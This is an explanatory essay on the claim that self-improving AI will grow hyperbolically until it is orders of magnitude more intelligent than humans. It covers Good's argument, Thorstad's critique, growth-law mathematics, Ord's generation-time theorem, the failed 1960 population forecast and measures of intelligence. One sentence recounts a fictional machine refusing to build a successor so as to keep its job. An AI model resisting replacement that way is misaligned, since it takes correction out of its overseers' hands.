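# Hyperbolic growth in machine intelligence, and what "orders of magnitude beyond human" means

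## What the claim says

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems become good enough at AI research to design better AI systems, which then design still better ones, until machines far surpass humans. The idea dates from the late 1950s and has many versions. In one version, which is more specific than most about the shape and size of the process, the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems will grow hyperbolically until it exceeds that of typical humans by orders of magnitude. General intelligence is, roughly, the ability to perform or learn well across a wide range of cognitive tasks. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a system three orders of magnitude beyond a human would have a thousand times as much general intelligence. Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage rate of increase rises as a power of the quantity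 itself, which makes the formula reach infinity at a finite date.

People are already spending money on related ideas. Axios, in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), reported that laboratories and investors are increasingly organising around the possibility that a self-improvement loop is starting to close. Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI, and Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. His forecast is about who will do the research. It includes no growth law and no figure for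 how much more intelligent the successors would be, so someone could accept it in full and still reject the hyperbolic claim.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good was writing about such a process by 1959. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) he imagined putting a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, after which an "explosion" would occur and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. In a later version, Good (1962) expected the explosive development to come in science. The passage that later writers quote is from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and it is short enough to lay out line by line:

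1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Line 3 doesn't specify what the new machines are better than. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) filled in the missing steps in *The Singularity*. A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, that machine can therefore design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is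 a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

That last "if" needs some defence. Good knew a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He did not think this was a great obstacle, because the machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment.

Even if all of this is right, each machine could design a better one forever without intelligence ever passing a fixed limit. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence, and the successive improvements are 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, no machine reaches 200. Good's premises also don't fix how long each generation takes. He gave no growth law and didn't say how many times more intelligent than a human his machines would be. Later writers added the hyperbola and the orders of magnitude. The multiples Good did give were about money. He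 guessed that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, an ultraintelligent one could be built for double the cost, and he suggested valuing it at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth to the world of the economist J. M. Keynes.

### Thorstad's formulation

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who opposes the stronger claim, states it carefully in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He divides it into a quantity, a claim about how that quantity grows, and an endpoint.

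The quantity said to grow is the general intelligence of artificial agents. Talk of its growth assumes that general intelligence is an unambiguous concept and that it applies coherently to machines. Thorstad knows that critics dispute both assumptions, but he grants them for the sake of argument, as well as the assumption that machines may come near human intelligence. His one exception is for claims that machines will reach very large multiples of human intelligence. He asks what notion of intelligence could make those claims true and still support the hypothesis.

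The claim requires growth in machine intelligence to accelerate and to last. Thorstad describes hyperbolic growth as the most common model of an intelligence explosion, although his summary is looser, allowing "prolonged exponential or even hyperbolic growth". He emphasises that the growth must be "sustained", and gives world population as a cautionary example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 implied that continued hyperbolic growth would make it infinite by 2026. In 2019, however, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Rapid growth up to today is therefore weak evidence of rapid growth through several more orders of magnitude.

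The endpoint is a break in human history, after which agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than people firmly control human destiny. This combines a claim about relative intelligence with a claim about power, and it is not obvious that either requires the other. A commenter under *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the break comes when humans stop being the smartest agents in the world, so a few days of explosive growth might be enough. A reply countered that growth which soon stops gives something like the rise in population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly comparable to crossing the event horizon of a black hole. The commenter seems to have the better case about control, since people could lose it to machines that outmatch them by a modest margin. But the hypothesis as Thorstad states it includes the large ratio,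 which requires growth to continue well past the human level (unless it comes in one or two great leaps).

The word "singularity" also causes confusion because it has several meanings. In mathematics it can refer to a point at which a quantity goes to infinity, as a hyperbola does. Thorstad uses it for the historical break. Chalmers uses it for an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not any quantity goes to infinity. He argues only that there will be AI far beyond the human level, so disproving hyperbolic growth would not refute that conclusion.

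### Absolute and relative growth

The strength of the growth claim depends on what "growth rate" means. Absolute growth is the change in a quantity over a period, so going from 1 to 2 units of intelligence counts the same as going from 2 to 3. Relative growth is that change as a proportion of the starting amount, so going from 1 to 2 counts the same as going from 2 to 4. Economists and demographers usually mean relative growth when they quote a growth rate.

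Whether exponential growth is accelerating depends on whether growth is measured in absolute or relative terms. A quantity that doubles every two years adds 1 unit, then 2, then 4, then 8, so its absolute growth speeds up, but its relative growth stays at 100% every two years. Under hyperbolic growth, both speed up.

Thorstad uses two calculations to show how strong an assumption an intelligence explosion requires. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold rise would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, the same rise would take twenty years, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. He concludes that exponential growth is often too slow to count as an explosion, which is why most writers have had faster growth in mind.

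The sums are correct, but they depend on the doubling times he chose. With a doubling time of one month, exponential growth would produce the thousandfold rise in ten months. So evidence that AI is improving very fast is not enough to tell whether its growth is exponential or hyperbolic. The hyperbolic claim adds that the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

Both sums also assume that a percentage increase in intelligence means something. It is much less clear what 2% more intelligence would be than what 2% more people would be, and a relative growth rate for intelligence has no meaning until someone defines such an increase.

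### Accepting some parts and not others

Many people who expect an intelligence explosion do not endorse every part of the claim. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a chain of events by which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole. That is a more demanding standard than Thorstad's (the average human) or Good's (any single person, however clever), but their definition includes no growth law. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI that can substitute for human research labour could compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. This measure uses years of ordinary progress, so it does not require measuring intelligence.

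Others may accept that growth will be faster than any exponential but deny that it will be hyperbolic. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, identifies a neglected class of growth laws that fit this view, because they never reach infinity at a finite date. He argues that growth that does reach infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time AI systems take to complete each round of improvement would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

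A different commenter on the digest of Thorstad's paper took the opposite approach, keeping the possibility of hyperbolic growth but giving up the ratio of intelligences. They agreed with Thorstad that nobody has defined "intelligence" well enough to support rigorous arguments, and thought the best arguments were closer to economics. If investment in AI research lowers the price of a researcher-year, or its machine equivalent, fast enough, the amount of effective research could grow hyperbolically. This would not show that AI systems will be "orders of magnitude smarter than humans", but it could mean that AI does orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than people, which may matter nearly as much in practice. One can at least try to count researcher-years, so a person can hold this view while thinking that "a thousand times more intelligent" is meaningless.

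Thorstad's own position is different again. He lets the quantity through and attacks the growth.

### Explosions of speed and of output

A speed explosion is a rapid increase in how fast computers run. Chalmers traces the argument for one to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In the argument, researchers double computing speed with every two years of work, and human-level AI systems then take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one calendar year, the next six months, and the next three. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, at which point the formula gives infinite speed. Throughout, the machines have the same thoughts faster, without becoming any cleverer.

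Chalmers treats the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion as logically independent, though he thinks they work well together. In his combined example, each round of two subjective years yields a machine that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Without physical limits, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four calendar years, but speed would grow much faster. Intelligence takes 73 rounds to increase a thousandfold, and by then speed has increased by a factor of about 10²².

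Speed is harder to separate from intelligence than the arithmetic suggests. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines a virtual society in which the inhabitants and their surroundings all speed up together. The inhabitants would notice only that the world outside seemed to slow down. He also imagines a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe games, where extra speed could not produce an intelligence explosion because a perfect strategy exists and is easy to learn. But if an agent speeds up while its surroundings do not, it has more time to think about each thing it observes and should make better decisions, at least up to a point. Hutter concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is not trivial to draw. Chalmers stipulates that more speed with no other relevant change does not count as more intelligence. Without some such rule, people could disagree about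 whether a human-level system running a thousand times faster is a thousand times more intelligent or no more intelligent than before.

An economic explosion concerns the output of goods and services. Hutter quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who estimated that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once farming began, and every fifteen years in the industrial era. Hanson argued that superhuman machine intelligence might bring another such jump, to a doubling every month or even every week. Thorstad treats such economic claims as separate from the singularity hypothesis and weaker than it. He considers them highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

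Growth in machine intelligence and growth in economic output are connected. Thorstad notes that, on leading theories of economic growth, rapid technological progress from AI leads to runaway growth in output. Both kinds of growth also depend on the same opposing forces. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says an economic explosion happens if machines improving themselves outweigh the diminishing returns to research. But fast growth in output doesn't imply great intelligence, because an economy might double every month by running an enormous number of machines of ordinary ability.

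### Questions for a judge of the claim

Assessing the hyperbolic claim requires answering several questions. It helps to take them in this order, because a growth rate has no meaning until there is something to measure.

1. What does hyperbolic growth look like, and how could an observer tell it from exponential growth, or from a curve that is about to flatten?
2. Which measure (that is, which rule for assigning a number to each AI system) is supposed to follow the curve?
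3. Can a single number stand for general intelligence, when a system may be strong at some tasks and weak at others?
4. Does the scale of that number support multiples and percentages, or only a ranking?
5. If multiples do make sense, what would it mean for a system to be a hundred or a thousand times more intelligent than a typical human?
6. Would AI systems doing AI research produce the feedback that hyperbolic growth requires, or would diminishing returns and bottlenecks win?
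7. Does the record of measured AI progress so far look anything like the curve?

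## How to recognise hyperbolic growth

Models of self-improving AI usually tie the speed at which capability rises to the capability already reached. Let A be the number that some measure assigns to the best AI system at a given time. The standard equation is

dA/dt = kA^p

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A is rising, k is a positive constant that sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent (some papers call it r). Dividing both sides by A gives the relative growth rate, kA^(p−1). As A grows, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1, and rises if p is above 1.

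### Solving the equation

When p = 1 the solution is exponential:

A(t) = A₀e^(kt)

A₀ is the starting value, and A doubles every 0.693/k units of time. For any other p, collecting the terms in A on one side and integrating gives

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

If p is below 1, the bracket gets steadily larger, A grows no faster than a power of time, and each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = ½, A eventually grows like t², and with p = 0 it grows linearly.

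If p is above 1, then 1−p is negative and the bracket shrinks as time passes. A is the bracket raised to a negative power, so A goes to infinity when the bracket reaches zero. That happens at

t* = 1/((p−1)kA₀^(p−1))

The curve is a hyperbola, and t* is the date of its vertical asymptote, the line it approaches but never touches. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, derives the same date and notes that it moves later without limit as p falls towards 1. A hyperbola with p barely above 1 can therefore look like an exponential for a very long time.

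An observer could look for two features of the solution. First, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, so doubling times halve at each step if p = 2 but shrink by only about 7% if p = 1.1. Second, the relative growth rate at time t is 1/((p−1)(t* − t)), so a plot of 1 divided by that rate against time is a straight line that falls to zero at t*. For exponential growth, the same plot is flat.

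### Solomonoff's series

The speed explosion that Chalmers describes, in which successive doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, is the case p = 2. The total time in years is S = 2 + 1 + ½ + …. Halving every term gives the same series without its first term, so S/2 = S − 2 and S = 4. Most of the growth comes at the end. The tenth doubling, which takes the increase past a thousandfold, finishes about a day and a half before the four years are up, and infinitely many more doublings must happen in the remaining time.

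This series is a simplification. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, began with the cost of computing, which was halving about every four years. He supposed that the percentage rate of improvement was proportional to the size of the computer science community. If machines doubled the size of that community, the cost would halve in two years instead of four. He wrote c for the size of the community, human and artificial together (with c = 1 at the start), x for the computing power that a dollar buys, and R for yearly spending on AI:

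dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac, with a = 0.1733

The first equation describes how money buys artificial researchers, and the second describes how researchers make computing cheaper. Together they give dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R. When c is large, the squared term dominates, so growth is hyperbolic with p = 2.

If a year's spending would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price, c reaches infinity in about 11 years. With ten times as much spending it takes a little under five years, and with a tenth as much it takes a little over 21. A hundredfold difference in spending therefore changes the time by less than a factor of five.

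Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that such infinities in science usually mean that the equations break down as the date approaches. He did expect growth by a factor of at least 100 within the 11 years.

### Why early data cannot settle the matter

Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that, if constant, would double it every year (k = 0.693). Growth is exponential if p is 1, but if p is 1.1 it is hyperbolic, with an asymptote 14.4 years away. A third possibility is logistic growth, which follows dA/dt = kA − kA²/K and levels off at a ceiling K, here set at 1,000.

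| Years | Exponential | Hyperbola, p = 1.1 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 70 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 135,000 | 506 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 943 |

After two years, the largest value is only about 11% above the smallest, even though one of these processes is heading for infinity and another for a plateau. Telling them apart is harder for a real observer, who doesn't know the starting growth rate and has to estimate it from the same data. An exponential that matches the hyperbola at the start and at two years differs from it by only 3% at one year, and few measures of AI capability are precise enough to detect that difference.

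Five years of data are more useful. An exponential that matches the hyperbola at the start and at five years reaches 8.4 at two and a half years, while the hyperbola reaches only 6.7, so decent measurements would show that the growth rate was rising. The logistic curve is harder to distinguish from an exponential. It is 3% below the exponential at five years, and the difference becomes obvious only around the tenth year, when the logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling.

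The growth law can also change partway. In Kendiukhov's model, human engineers of fixed ability improve AI exponentially until it matches them, and then AI takes over the engineering and p jumps to 2. He illustrates this with processor performance, which he admits is a crude stand-in for intelligence. If performance doubles every 18 months and a human brain has 100 times the performance of current machines, exponential growth lasts about ten years and the asymptote comes just over two years later. Even perfect data from the first ten years would show only exponential growth. Kendiukhov notes that AI might take over gradually, in which case some acceleration would be visible earlier.

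### Super-exponential growth without an asymptote

The power law kA^p is only one way for growth to feed on itself. Ord replaces it with an unspecified function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A), and works out how long A takes to reach any given height. A small gain dA takes dA/f(A) units of time. Adding up these times all the way from A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition, A reaches infinity at that date. If it is infinite, A is finite at every date, however fast it grows. f(A) must also stay positive as A rises, or growth stops. Substituting kA^p for f(A) gives the earlier formula for t* when p is above 1, and an infinite integral when p is 1 or less.

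If f(A) = A log A, the relative growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, so A has no vertical asymptote and stays finite at every point in time. A grows as a double exponential, meaning its logarithm grows exponentially. If the logarithm doubles every year, a quantity that starts at 10 reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three, and 10¹⁰²⁴ after ten.

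Ord uses "singular growth" for any growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, because not all of it is hyperbolic. Some of his examples, with constants left out, are:

| dA/dt | How A grows | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | t² | No |
| A | e^t | No |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | No |
| A (log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | Yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | Yes |
| e^A | −log(t* − t) | Yes |

Squaring the logarithm in A log A is enough to produce an asymptote, so the range between exponential and singular growth is very narrow and can look like a curiosity. Ord thinks A log A could arise if the two factors have different origins. For example, A might be the number of AI researchers, each of whom contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number because researchers learn a little from each other. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the same form because he thought a finite world could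 hardly yield infinite knowledge. But Ord concedes that growth would drop out of this narrow range if ideas became even slightly harder to find. He gives this kind of growth more weight only because of what happens when improvement comes in steps.

### Improvement in steps

In the equations so far, every tiny gain in A immediately speeds up the next one. Actual AI development is lumpier: a laboratory has to design and train a system before that system can help with its successor. Ord represents this with a difference equation, in which Aₙ is the capability after n rounds:

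Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the continuous version reaches infinity after one unit of time. The stepwise version goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, and so on. It grows extremely fast, but every number in the sequence is finite, because it is reached in finitely many steps that each add a finite amount. For the same reason, a process with one step per unit of time can't reach infinity at a finite date, whatever f is.

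The steps don't all have to take the same time, though. Ord calls the time that round n takes the generation time, Tₙ, and proves a theorem about when A reaches infinity at a finite date. It does so if and only if both of these hold:

1. The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum.
2. The improvements in A, added up over all rounds, have an infinite sum.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, so A is still finite at that date. If the improvements have a finite sum, A never passes a fixed limit. If the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements have an infinite sum, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date and carry A past every level.

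Generation times of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on meet the first condition, since they add up to 1. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but they fail the condition because their sum grows without limit, so a process with those times never completes infinitely many rounds. The second condition is easy to meet. Adding 1 to A in every round is enough, as is adding ½, then ⅓, then ¼ and so on. Whether growth is singular therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly the rounds shorten, rather than on how much each one adds to A.

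Two extreme cases from Ord show that whether growth has a singularity tells us little about how large A will be at a given time. In the first, the generation time of round n is 1/n, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. This process has no singularity, but if A starts at 1, it goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, then passes 10⁶⁰⁰ in the fourth round, after only 2.1 units of time. In the second, the generation time is 1/n^1.01, and each round adds 1/n to A. This process reaches a singularity after about 100.6 units of time, but at time 100 A has gained only about 500. The first process is therefore the greater concern for anyone interested in orders of magnitude.

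A continuous equation often describes a stepwise process well. Ord's example is the howl of a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker. The volume rises in steps, but at a distance of 30 metres each step lasts about a tenth of a second, so there is no need to model them. The approximation works in the middle of the curve but fails near the asymptote, where a hyperbola requires A to double in less time than a single round takes. Ord gets the same result without discrete steps, using a continuous equation in which growth now depends on capability some fixed time ago.

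### Why rising growth rates are not enough

A growth rate can rise without the growth being hyperbolic, although under the power law a rising rate always means p above 1 and hence a hyperbola. Suppose that some measure of AI capability, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Ord points out that if this pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is more than a thousandfold in the first year and faster than any exponential in the long run, but it has no asymptote. The growth rate in this example rises by equal amounts in equal times, whereas in hyperbolic growth it rises as a power of A, so every doubling of A multiplies the rate by the same factor.

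Shrinking doubling times can mislead in the same way. Suppose each generation of AI takes one year, and successive generations multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time is 12 months in the first year, then 6, 3 and 1.5, like the shrinking times in Solomonoff's series. But each generation still takes a year, so A never reaches infinity. To tell whether growth is singular, an observer has to track generation times as well as doubling times. Ord suggests that it may be good policy to require leading AI companies to report them, especially for the main stages of training.

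A finite record covers only part of the range of A, but whether the blow-up integral is finite depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, and stronger growth at a higher level can make up for weak growth at a lower one. Measuring p above 1 over some range is therefore evidence for an explosion, and measuring it below 1 is evidence against, but neither is proof without a further assumption about the shape of f. Near the border, tiny differences in f decide the outcome, and measurements of AI capability are rough. Even whether growth counts as super-exponential may depend on the scale chosen for A.

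### A floor on generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops through which AI might improve AI vary widely in length. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades, designing a better training run takes months, and an AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower loops advance too.

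If each round keeps multiplying A by the same factor but the generation time stops falling, growth settles into an exponential. (If each round adds a fixed amount instead, it settles into a straight line.) Ord sketches a sequence of phases on this basis:

- At first people do the research and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
- AI takes over more and more of the work, generation times fall, and growth is super-exponential.
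- Generation times reach their floor. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
- A approaches some ceiling and levels off.

A floor on generation time always removes the asymptote, but a low floor delays large multiples less than a high one. In Solomonoff's series, if each doubling of A is one generation, a thousandfold increase takes just under four years with no floor. A floor of one month makes it about four years and four months, a floor of six months makes it seven years, and a floor of one year makes it eleven. With a low floor, someone could be wrong about the hyperbola and still be almost exactly right about the date of the thousandfold increase. But if A has a ceiling at fifty times the human level, it can't reach a thousand times that level under any growth law.

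### The population forecast of 1960

The period covered by the best-known hyperbolic forecast, *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), has now ended. *Doomsday* suggested that among creatures that communicate, such as people, a larger population might survive and multiply better because its members can cooperate against nature. The usual view is that crowding slows population growth because members compete for food. *Doomsday* instead assumed that the relative growth rate rises as a power of the population, which makes growth hyperbolic.

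They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. This corresponds to a growth exponent p of about 2.01. The typical error was around 7%, which is remarkable for two thousand years of population estimates. The formula reaches infinity in mid-November 2026, and they named Friday the 13th, which was also von Foerster's 115th birthday. The precision was a joke, since their own margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population, and wanted to dramatise where accelerating growth leads.

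The fitted constants are consistent with the population at the time, but the paper derives one wrong figure from them. It gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time left until doomsday, whereas the constants imply 0.503, about half, as expected when p is close to 2. The table compares the formula with figures from the World Bank's *Population, Total for World* (2026), taking each year at its midpoint.

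| Year | Formula | Actual | Growth over the next year, formula | Growth over the next year, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 18.4% | 0.8% |

For three decades the forecast looked good, and even slightly low. According to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern found that it did better than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". World Bank figures confirm that the population was ahead that year, by about 7%. It fell below the formula's value only between 1993 and 1994.

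The growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. According to the United Nations figures in Statistics Times' *World Population* (2025), it peaked at 2.28% in 1963, when the formula gave about 1.6%. This faster growth pushed the population above the formula's total. From about 1975 the population grew more slowly than the formula predicted, and by 1987 it was growing at 1.8% a year instead of 2.6%, but it took almost twenty years for the formula's total to catch up. Someone who compared only the totals would have thought that growth was still hyperbolic long after it had stopped accelerating.

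It failed because people started having fewer children, which didn't require a shortage of room or food. UA.News puts the global fertility rate today at slightly less than half its 1960 level. In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the economist Javier Birchenall argued that the mathematics was sound and the mistake was treating a temporary demographic pattern as a timeless law.

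Ord's theorem implies that the formula would have failed anyway, because a population's generation time, the average age of parents when their children are born, can't shrink towards zero. In mid-2020 the formula predicted that the population would double in about three years, which would have required most women of childbearing age to have a baby nearly every year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) put world population at 8.2 billion in July 2026, four months before the formula's doomsday, and projected a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092.

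### Hyperbolas over a limited range

Almost nobody who models growth with a hyperbola expects the quantity to become infinite, so the model's failure near that point is not in itself a reason to reject it. Ord argues that every simple growth law has a limited range. An exponential, for example, describes bacteria in a dish well until they run short of food. If AI capability levels off many orders of magnitude above where it started, a hyperbola might fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability. Ord says the model would count as a success if it predicted that range much better than an equally simple curve and also explained why growth was speeding up.

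The population formula passes part of this test. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told Tiroler Tageszeitung that it fits the data exceptionally well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century. Ord recounts that the economist Michael Kremer later found that the population's relative growth rate over the past million years had been roughly proportional to its size, and explained this with a model that links people and technology and produces hyperbolic growth. Under exponential growth, the relative rate would have stayed constant.

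Kendiukhov suggests also using t* to forecast when the pattern of growth must change. For population, that forecast was true but not very informative, because the change came in the 1960s and 1970s, about half a century before the asymptote, and nothing in the formula indicated it.

Von Foerster and colleagues thought their extrapolation was safe because doomsday was only 4% further along the calendar than their last data point. But it went much further when measured in doublings, because their formula gives slightly less than five doublings over the two thousand years of data and infinitely many in the 69 years still to come. The hyperbola stayed close to the actual population for a little under one doubling after 1960, while a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings.

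## Choosing a measure of machine intelligence

Anyone who wants to apply dA/dt = kA^p to AI must first decide what A is, and Ord finds it "remarkably unclear" what it should represent. Von Foerster and his colleagues could fit a growth law to population because demographers count people, but researchers have no agreed way to measure intelligence. Even among those who agree that intelligence is real and important, some define it as capability and others as capability relative to inputs such as data and computing power.

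A good measure for the hyperbolic claim would cover a wide range of cognitive tasks, leave plenty of room above the human level, and assign a typical human a number that can serve as the unit for multiples. Researchers would also have to be able to compute it. Each of the five candidates below meets only some of these requirements.

### The Legg-Hutter score

*Universal Intelligence* (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, 2007) proposes the broadest candidate. It informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expresses each part of that definition mathematically. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment responds to those actions with new observations and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads.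 The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is $1 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one.

The agent's value in an environment, V, is its expected total reward there. Legg and Hutter allow only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1. Suppose a version of the coin game pays ½ for a correct guess in the first round, ¼ in the second, ⅛ in the third and so on. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, so its V is ½. An agent that always guesses two heads has a V of ¼.

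Shrinking rewards also determine how much early success counts relative to late success. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 per round and then earns 1.0. The first agent leads 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails 900 to 936 after 1,000. Which agent is better depends on how much weight the observer gives to early rewards, and in their scheme each environment's rewards already include that weighting.

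There are infinitely many environments, so it is impossible to weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the facts. The score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe has a weight of about a millionth, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth.

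Under this formula, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing useful in the others. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation, and usually repeats the best of them, would score higher.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because finding K(μ) means ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general method for telling whether a program will eventually produce the right output or run forever. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating the score by generating random programs, using them as test environments and weighting the results by program length. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses the score only as theoretical grounding for the idea that intelligence forms a continuum extending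 past the human level. The report acknowledges the criticism that average performance across all computable worlds may be the wrong thing to measure in systems that have to be useful in the real world.

Even an exact computation would depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language, or "reference machine" in Legg and Hutter's terms, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Switching languages changes each K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. But if the translator takes 100 bits, an environment's weight could change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

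Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads to either "heaven" (a reward of 1 forever) or "hell" (a reward of 0 forever), and they choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. An agent then scores above 0.999 if its first action is the right one and below 0.001 if it is the wrong one, so two agents that differ only in their first action can have scores three orders of magnitude apart. Similar constructions can make almost any agent, including one that does nothing, look close to maximally intelligent. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

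They consider these reference machines unnatural, but excluding them is hard. Legg and Hutter had proposed allowing only simple machines, and expected that switching between those would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. However, simplicity is itself relative to some machine, and an earlier attempt to single out a natural one failed. The hyperbolic claim also needs more than a stable ranking. One system could score higher than another under two reasonable reference machines, but twice as high under one and fifty times as high under the other.

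No agent can score more than 1, whichever machine one picks, because the weights add up to at most 1 and so do the rewards in each environment. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward, and which no computer could run exactly. If a typical human scores h, no system can score more than 1/h times as much. If h is 0.2, the limit is five times the human score. A system a thousand times as intelligent as a human is possible only if h is below 0.001.

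Nobody knows what h is. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might compare well with people overall. Hutter later doubted that people are near the top of the scale but could not rule it out. Leike and Hutter think it natural to choose weights under which an agent acting at random scores ½. If people do better than random with those weights, no possible system is twice as intelligent as a person by that measure.

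Small differences in the score might still matter a lot. Hutter imagines a society of agents close to the maximum score, in which a tiny advantage decides which ones survive. He also notes that replacing a score I with 1/(1 − I) would give a number that goes to infinity as I approaches 1, without changing what any system can do. He finds the original scale more plausible.

### Chollet's measure and ARC-AGI-3

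In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argues against measuring skill itself, because a developer can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. If two systems learn an unfamiliar game, neither with a head start, and one needs ten hours of practice to reach the standard the other reaches in a thousand, the first is more intelligent by his definition.

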